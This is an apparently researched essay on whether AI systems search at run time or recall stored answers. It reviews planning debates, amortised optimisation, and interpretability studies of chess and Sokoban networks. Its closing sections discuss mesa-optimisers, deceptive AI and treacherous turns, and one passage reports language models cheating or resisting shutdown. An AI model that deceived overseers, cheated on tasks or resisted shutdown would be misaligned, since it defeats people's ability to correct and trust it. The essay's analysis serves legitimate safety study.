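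Blockhead also has a visual system that keeps a few markers on points in the scene. To free a block from under a pile, it moves a marker to the top of the pile, puts the top block on the table and repeats. It doesn't have to identify the blocks in the pile, so the same procedure works for a vast number of arrangements. The marker positions are part of Blockhead's state, so its actions don't depend on the current scene alone. The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which Chapman admitted worked unrealistically, since it took the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. But he wrote the whole program in a day, so the design work didn't grow with the number of arrangements either.

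Chapman's general point was that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, but useful functions have structure. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image's pixels also needs an exponentially large circuit.

Schoppers defended his plans as stores of ready-made reactions in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989). They save time when the robot has to respond, but they need more storage. He disliked both extremes but was willing to use more storage than Ginsberg. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for only some situations. He thought his opponents accepted this distinction.

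*Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) reports that with N blocks there are roughly N^N possible states, but that the size of Schoppers's plans grows only as N³. The plans stay small because their rules contain variables, so one rule can apply to many different blocks. Going from five blocks to ten multiplies the number of states by about three million and the size of the plan by about eight.

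In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) proved that some problems force a choice between storage and time. They constructed a family of planning problems for which no universal plan can be small, fast and complete, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and complete if it reaches the goal whenever this is possible. Reaching the goal in these problems amounts to solving a logic puzzle, so a plan with all three properties would quickly solve every puzzle of a given size using little stored information.

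Giving up one of the requirements makes the other two easy to meet. A decision tree with the right action for every state is complete and fast but may be enormous. A planner that makes a new plan before every step and carries out only the first action is complete and small but may be very slow. Such a planner must always find the shortest plan. Jonsson and Bäckström describe one that doesn't, and it turns a switch on and off forever because each new plan begins with an unnecessary flick of the switch.

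### Direct and amortised optimisation

In machine learning, Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls these alternatives direct and amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation solves each case when it arises. In amortised optimisation, a system learns from a collection of cases and their solutions, then uses what it has learned to answer new cases with little computation. It is called amortised because the computation used for learning is spread over many later uses. A chess program that searches through possible moves optimises directly, while a neural network that has learned to name a good move without searching is amortised.

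Square roots make a small example. Newton's method finds the square root of a by starting with a guess g and repeatedly replacing it with

(g + a/g) / 2

Starting from a guess of 1, Newton's method estimates the square root of 2 as 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. An amortised method might instead fit a straight line to two solved cases, the square roots of 1 and 4. The line estimates the square root of a as (a + 2)/3. For a = 2 this gives 1.333, about 6% too low, after a single calculation. For a = 100 it gives 34 instead of 10. Newton's method needs more steps for 100 than for 2, but after six steps from the same starting guess its answer is correct to three decimal places. More examples between 1 and 4 would improve the learned curve in that range, but it could still be badly wrong at 100.

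The two methods also work well together. For a = 2, if Newton's method starts from the line's estimate of 1.333, it reaches 1.4142 in two steps instead of three. Millidge notes that the Go program AlphaGo combines them similarly, using learned judgements to start its search in promising places and to evaluate positions without playing them out. He thinks people also do both, acting mostly out of habit but planning when a task is new and important enough.

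Direct optimisation needs less data. A chess program can search using only the rules, while an amortised player has to learn from millions of games. Direct optimisation can also handle unfamiliar cases, provided its model covers them. The heater that searched a simulation with closed windows failed when someone opened one. Searching becomes much harder if there are many possible actions, chance events or hidden information. A commenter on the essay added that small errors in a long plan build up quickly, so practical planners replan after each new observation. These planners therefore depend on feedback as much as a thermostat does.

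Whether amortising saves computation depends on how often the system uses what it has learned. Coffey's method for buildings takes 100,000 optimisations to fill a table with five condition variables. A run-time solver that chose settings every fifteen minutes would perform about 35,000 optimisations a year, so it would take almost three years to perform as many. The table can still be worthwhile in the first year, because the designer's computer can work for weeks, whereas a run-time solver must choose the building's settings within minutes.

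Millidge's description of amortised systems fits the precomputation view. He says that in a new situation, a trained amortised policy only generalises from what it learned and doesn't optimise for reward, because all the optimising happened in training. But he allows that solving the problem directly might be the best way to produce the right answers, in which case training could create a direct optimiser inside the learned mapping. One commenter thought he should have given this possibility more weight.

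### A new setting or a new objective

Storage becomes a more serious problem if the goal can change. The heater's designer provided for changes in the target temperature, so turning the dial from 20 to 22 °C changes one number in the formula, and on a 10 °C day the room settles at 21.7 °C instead of 20 °C. But the dial has no setting for "warm by seven in the morning, using as much cheap night-time electricity as possible". The same heater could do this only with a different control law.

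A table grows quickly when it has to allow for new objectives. For the marker on the ring, a table that brings the marker to position 0 has four rows, and one with a dial for choosing the final position has 16. Suppose the user can instead give each position a penalty from 0 to 9, and wants the marker to finish at the position with the lowest penalty. There are 10,000 ways to set the four penalties, so the table needs 40,000 rows. For a ring with ten positions, it would need 100 billion.

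A program could control the ten-position ring by using nine comparisons to find the lowest cost and a subtraction to find the right shift. This is a search in the strict sense, since the program picks the best of several candidates by an objective it represents. The search is worth doing at run time because the program doesn't receive the objective until then. If the designer knew that the user would only want three sets of costs, a table with 30 rows would be enough.

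### Dividing a fixed budget

A participant in the discussion of Millidge's essay said there was no good model yet of how to divide a fixed amount of computation between direct and amortised optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, had given a deliberately simple model of a related choice. In it, a training process has a fixed budget P of optimisation power, measured by how many times a process can halve the set of candidates it is choosing from. The trained system will face N kinds of situation.

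Training can spend an amount x on making the system better at optimising for itself, which contributes f(x) in every situation. It spends the rest on tuning the system's responses to particular kinds of situation, divided equally among them. The optimisation behind each response is then

f(x) + (P − x) / N

Spending one more unit on the general ability gains f′(x), the slope of f, and loses 1/N in tuning. The best x is therefore where f′(x) = 1/N, if there is such a point within the budget. As N grows, the tuning is divided more ways, so the general ability becomes a better use of the budget.

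To put numbers in the formula, suppose P is 100 and f(x) is the square root of x, so that each extra unit spent on the general ability brings less than the one before. The best x is then N²/4, up to the limit of 100:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | From optimising at run time | From tuning | Total | Total with tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
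| 10 | 25 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Run-time optimisation barely helps with two kinds of situation, but it is worth the entire budget with 20. These numbers depend on f, and nobody knows the right f for a real system. The formula also leaves out the computing time each optimisation takes.

A more important weakness is the assumption that tuning for one kind of situation doesn't help in another. Blockhead is a counterexample, since a single routine handles 10⁵⁶ arrangements of blocks. Variety favours run-time optimisation only if the situations need different responses and no simple rule gives the right response for each.

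### What capable agents must contain

Other researchers have tried to prove what a capable system must contain, however it came about. Richens and colleagues give a method for recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices. It assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, never chooses at random and does nearly as well as possible on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and allows random choices.

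Nayebi uses the same kind of paired goals, at most k successes in n tries or more than k, and treats them as bets. If one bet would win 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that always chose the worse bet would win only a quarter as often as it could, a shortfall of 75%. A shortfall of only 7.5% therefore means that the agent chooses the worse bet 10% of the time.

As in Richens and colleagues' method, the point at which the agent switches bets reveals the action's chance of success. Nayebi estimates this chance by subtracting a half from the number of "more than k" bets and dividing by the number of tries. If the chance is 30% and there are ten tries, a perfect agent makes three such bets, so the estimate is 25%. With 100 tries, the estimate is 29.5%.

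Nayebi also proves results for agents that can't observe everything, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. An observer can't always recover the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices, because different hidden conditions may lead to the same choices. But to do well on suitable bets, the agent must remember enough to distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions. The heater's running total makes a simple distinction of this kind between mild and cold days, although the heater doesn't make bets. Nayebi cites a 2026 paper by Harwood and colleagues as another that recovers a model explicitly, in environments that the agent can fully observe.

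None of these theorems shows that a competent agent must search. An agent could choose its bets by storing the number 0.3 and checking whether k is less than 0.3 × n. The stored number is a fact about the environment, so this agent has a small model, but it makes each choice with one multiplication and one comparison. It may have to return to the same place repeatedly to carry out the tries, but it could do that by following a stored route.

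A theorem about search would have to connect an agent's behaviour to its internal structure, which is harder. *Behavior versus structure* points out that sorting programs all produce the same sorted list by different methods. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* provisionally defines an agent as something with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The theorems about models concern only the world model. The same essay suggests studying systems that perform well in many environments, and limiting the length of each system's description to exclude giant tables. It says there is not yet even a precise conjecture to prove.

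A limit on length would still allow short rules that work well without planning. The essay's example is a maze with no loops, where following the left-hand wall always leads to the end. This rule takes one sentence to write and works in new mazes of the same kind, but it doesn't compare routes. The essay therefore requires a wide variety of environments, so that such rules will fail in some.

Jonsson and Bäckström's result comes closest to showing that run-time work is necessary, because it applies to every possible mechanism. If the conjecture it depends on is true, any compact system that solves all the problems in their family must calculate for a very long time on some of them. But the calculation doesn't have to involve proposing and scoring candidates, and a system that meets only easier problems may not need it at all.

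## Do trained neural networks search or recall?

Training a neural network is optimisation at design time. The network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its responses, then usually stay the same while people use it. This seems to fit the precomputation view, with training replacing the engineer, but fixed weights could also encode a procedure that searches, like the solver in one of the two identical boxes. Researchers can't tell which from the outputs, but they can read every number that the network computes and change some of them while it runs.

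### What would count as run-time search

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that a network plans. The network must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions.

Researchers usually look for a plan by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a future action from the network's activations (the numbers its layers produce while processing an input). A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the future action, but the network may not use it. A stronger test is to alter the representation of the plan and see whether the action changes to match.

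Search, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, requires more than looking ahead, because it needs several candidates and an objective that scores them. A network that works out one likely future and acts on it is looking ahead, but it isn't comparing alternatives.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on position evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and it played without a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as a sign that networks arguably approach grandmaster level. This is amortised optimisation on a large scale, because Stockfish did the searching and the network learned from the results. We can't infer from the network's strength whether it also learned to look ahead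 internally.

Jenner and colleagues studied that question in a similar network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine uses the network to guide a search through possible moves. They used only the part of the network that chooses moves, which takes one position and gives a probability for each legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. Without the engine's search, this part still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

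"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the network Leela on puzzles chosen so that rules of thumb wouldn't solve them. It starts with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move, discards those that a weaker version of Leela can solve, and keeps the remaining ones that Leela solves, which leaves about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn separately.

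For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed a lot and the weaker network's changed little. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Doing it to the most sensitive other square, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

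A component in a later layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one of its 4,096 connections between squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

This is good but limited evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and the effects they found were weaker in puzzles where the opponent doesn't reply by capturing on the square just moved to. Their experiments also follow only the best line of play, so they don't show that the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025) went further in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several sequences,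 though this behavior varies greatly with the position.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

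When the earlier experiments were repeated on the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as before. Probes could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, Leela's estimate of the winner also favoured the correct move over the one it played.

The late layers seem to override the answer because they favour safe play, while the winning move is usually a sacrifice. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer to reduce the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before the change.

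Leela is trained to predict how often the engine's search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, which means the training objective was not at fault. These positions had probably never come up in training, so the network carried over a habit that worked well in ordinary games.

Leela computes an answer by looking ahead, but it also has learned habits that compete with that answer in the same forward pass, so "search or recall" is a poor way to put the question. Predictions of Leela's moves based on the look-ahead alone would have been wrong about thousands of puzzles.

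### Plans inside Sokoban networks

The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The networks in these studies are recurrent, meaning they keep an internal state from one move to the next, and they run three rounds of computation before each move. They learned from rewards alone, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game.

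Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether and in which direction a box would later leave it, and from which side the player would step onto it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes grew as the network ran, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one that worked replaced it. Bush and colleagues treat these examples as qualitative evidence that the network evaluates its plans. They also held the player still for the first five moves, giving the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded plans became more accurate, which would not happen if the network were recalling a stored answer.

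They then tried to change the network's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to mark the short route as never used and point the first step along the long route. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they made edits of similar size using randomly initialised probes.

| Layer edited | Player's route | Random baseline | Box's route | Random baseline |
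|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits based on real plans worked better than random edits in every case, but the exact gaps are uncertain because the random edits' results varied widely between probes.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how a network of this type builds its plans. Its state has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and they found that 59 of these hold parts of routes. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they stopped these 59 channels from carrying information between moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen route channels.

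The weights first mark a few squares next to each box and target. In each round they extend the marked routes by a few squares, continuing straight if possible. Walls produce negative numbers, and when a route runs into a wall, these spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes from a box survive, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a level with two equally good routes, and when they removed the connections responsible for this last step, both routes stayed active.

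The network represents candidate plans internally, eliminates bad ones, and acts differently when someone alters its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimiser, and that this settles whether mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist.

The network fits the definition least well on the requirement for a represented objective. Training subtracted 0.1 points for each move, but the numbers along a route don't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues were able to use this to make it take a longer one. The preference for short routes lies in how the procedure runs, just as the cost function disappeared from the solver's rule once the algebra was simplified. A strict reader of Hubinger and colleagues could therefore deny that the network is an optimiser, but it would be hard to call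 it a list of stored answers.

Later work fits this account. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) decodes plans from four Sokoban networks of different depths. A four-layer network started with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but they solved nearly the same share of levels, probably because the shallower network keeps planning while it moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other training runs, and Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether networks in general learn to plan in settings less tidy than a grid.

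### Language models as tables of circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, is the best-developed recent argument that language models mostly recall. Someone told in 2019 how capable the systems of early 2026 would be might well have predicted relentless optimisers that were almost impossible to control. The post argues that the real systems are capable but not much like such optimisers.

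The proposed explanation is that a language model contains a huge collection of circuits, which are small computations that each take a limited number of steps. Many of them share the same neurons, an arrangement called superposition. For each piece of text, some equally short process selects the circuits that apply. If this is right, the table's entries are small programs instead of answers.

A single pass through the network has a fixed number of steps, however hard the question, so it can't carry out a search that needs more. In an early version of GPT-3, the main calculations involve adding up 12,288 numbers. Adding them in pairs takes 14 rounds, and the pass contains a fixed number of such sums.

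The post also uses behaviour as evidence. Language models stuck on a problem often seem to try one strategy after another without learning much from the failures, and when they cheat or resist being shut down, they appear to act opportunistically and without hiding it carefully. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) cites findings that point in a similar direction, including that language models build most of their features in the early layers and that the later half of the layers often only refines the output probabilities. Leela's playing strength, by contrast, rises most steeply in its last few layers.

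Readers raised several objections:

- One thought the post greatly overestimated how many circuits fit into a network. *Circuits in Superposition 2* supports this with a calculation in which the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the amount of computation it can do on them grows only quadratically.
- The post treats each written word, or token, as a bottleneck that passes on only about ten bits. But a language model can also consult the internal states it computed for earlier tokens, which hold far more.
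- Shallow circuits can add up to something that isn't shallow. One reader compared them to logic gates, which are trivial one at a time and can be combined into any program.

The last objection is the most serious, and it applies to the feedback controllers too. A list of single steps was enough to carry out gradient descent, so we can't infer what the whole sequence does from the fact that every step is a lookup.

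*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the term "lookup table" for a claim about behaviour. It proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. It predicts that a task's rarity will explain language models' failures better than people's, for example when both play chess with slightly altered rules. This could be tested if "similar" were defined beforehand. Otherwise, any success could be attributed to a resemblance that nobody had noticed. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects to the word "just" in "just a lookup table" because it suggests that these models can't generalise, when there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms.

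### Planning before the next word

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may prepare for later ones. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, chose a rhyming word before starting a line and then wrote the line to lead to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for similar planning in other models, and distinguishes between reading a future word from the activations with a probe and changing what the model goes on to write by changing the activations. The first can be possible without the second, which occurs only in models of particular sizes and designs, so probes alone would make planning look more common than it is.

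A limited number of layers also allows more look-ahead than one might expect. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer that searches for a path through a network of linked points. With k layers, it can look ahead

1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps. That is 3 steps for four layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten, so each extra layer nearly doubles the distance. The proof also shows that training can produce this transformer from suitably chosen examples. It doesn't show that training on ordinary text does so, and the same paper cites a 2023 study in which language models struggled with proofs that branch.

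### Reasoning in writing

Current language models usually write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each new token takes another pass through the network. This removes the fixed limit on the number of steps. If a single pass could complete only one round of Newton's method for square roots, the model could write down each estimate, read it back and improve it on the next pass. Like the heater's running total, the written text builds up at run time, while the model's weights stay the same.

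Written reasoning can also include search in the strict sense. If a model writes a fix for a program, tests it, and writes another if it fails, it is generating candidates and keeping the one that scores best, even if it recalled every candidate. Trying one strategy after another, which the March 2026 post treated as a sign of shallow selection, is a crude search. Sandmann and colleagues cite a description of reasoning models as searching through possible chains of thought, with the language model guiding the search. Further training on the successful chains then stores some of the results in the weights, much as Leela's training does with the results of its engine's search.

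The March 2026 post leaves open how long chains of thought affect its theory, and says they may make the whole question moot. People disagree about how much they help. In a discussion of *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, one participant thought written reasoning would probably be sufficient for deep thinking, given enough training in its use, while its author expected the obstacle to last for more than a decade. Even so, anyone who claims that a language model only recalls now has to specify whether they mean one pass or the whole process of answering, for which the claim is much harder to defend.

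### Why the distinction matters for safety

People who worry about mesa-optimisers expect a searching system to stay competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong objective. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* contrasts two kinds of AI. One considers how its possible actions would affect the world and searches for those that best satisfy its goals, so it could choose to deceive people. The other reacts to situations by something like reflex. The essay suggests that people who expect training to remove any tendency to deceive are picturing the second kind.

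The March 2026 post argues that if language models are tables of shallow circuits, making them safe mostly means finding the bad circuits and training them away. Its very speculative estimate is that a model with a trillion weights holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for thorough training to check nearly all of them. One reader couldn't see what it would mean for a circuit that does addition or recalls a fact to be safe or unsafe. Another expected the result to hold only in situations like those in training. Both objections have merit, because the harm would come from how the circuits combine.

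The game-playing networks give some evidence about how well a network that searches handles new situations. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied adapted its plans when they added boxes or made walls appear and disappear, although its training had not included such changes. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had learned on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and to get it to solve a 40 by 40 board, they made the weights that extend its routes 40% stronger. Leela's look-ahead also worked in unfamiliar positions, but a habit overrode the result. A search inside a network therefore makes competent behaviour in new situations more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The network may also have abilities that its outputs don't reveal, and Sandmann and colleagues warn that these could surface when conditions change.

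The opposite inference, that a system without search is safe, is even weaker. Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that a learned system could optimise powerfully as a thermostat or a plant does, without comparing any options, and still be severely misaligned. He would not expect such a system to plan a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, but he adds that nobody understands mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident of this. If he is right, looking for internal plans could help detect deliberate deception, but it would miss a system that pushes steadily towards a bad outcome by feedback alone.
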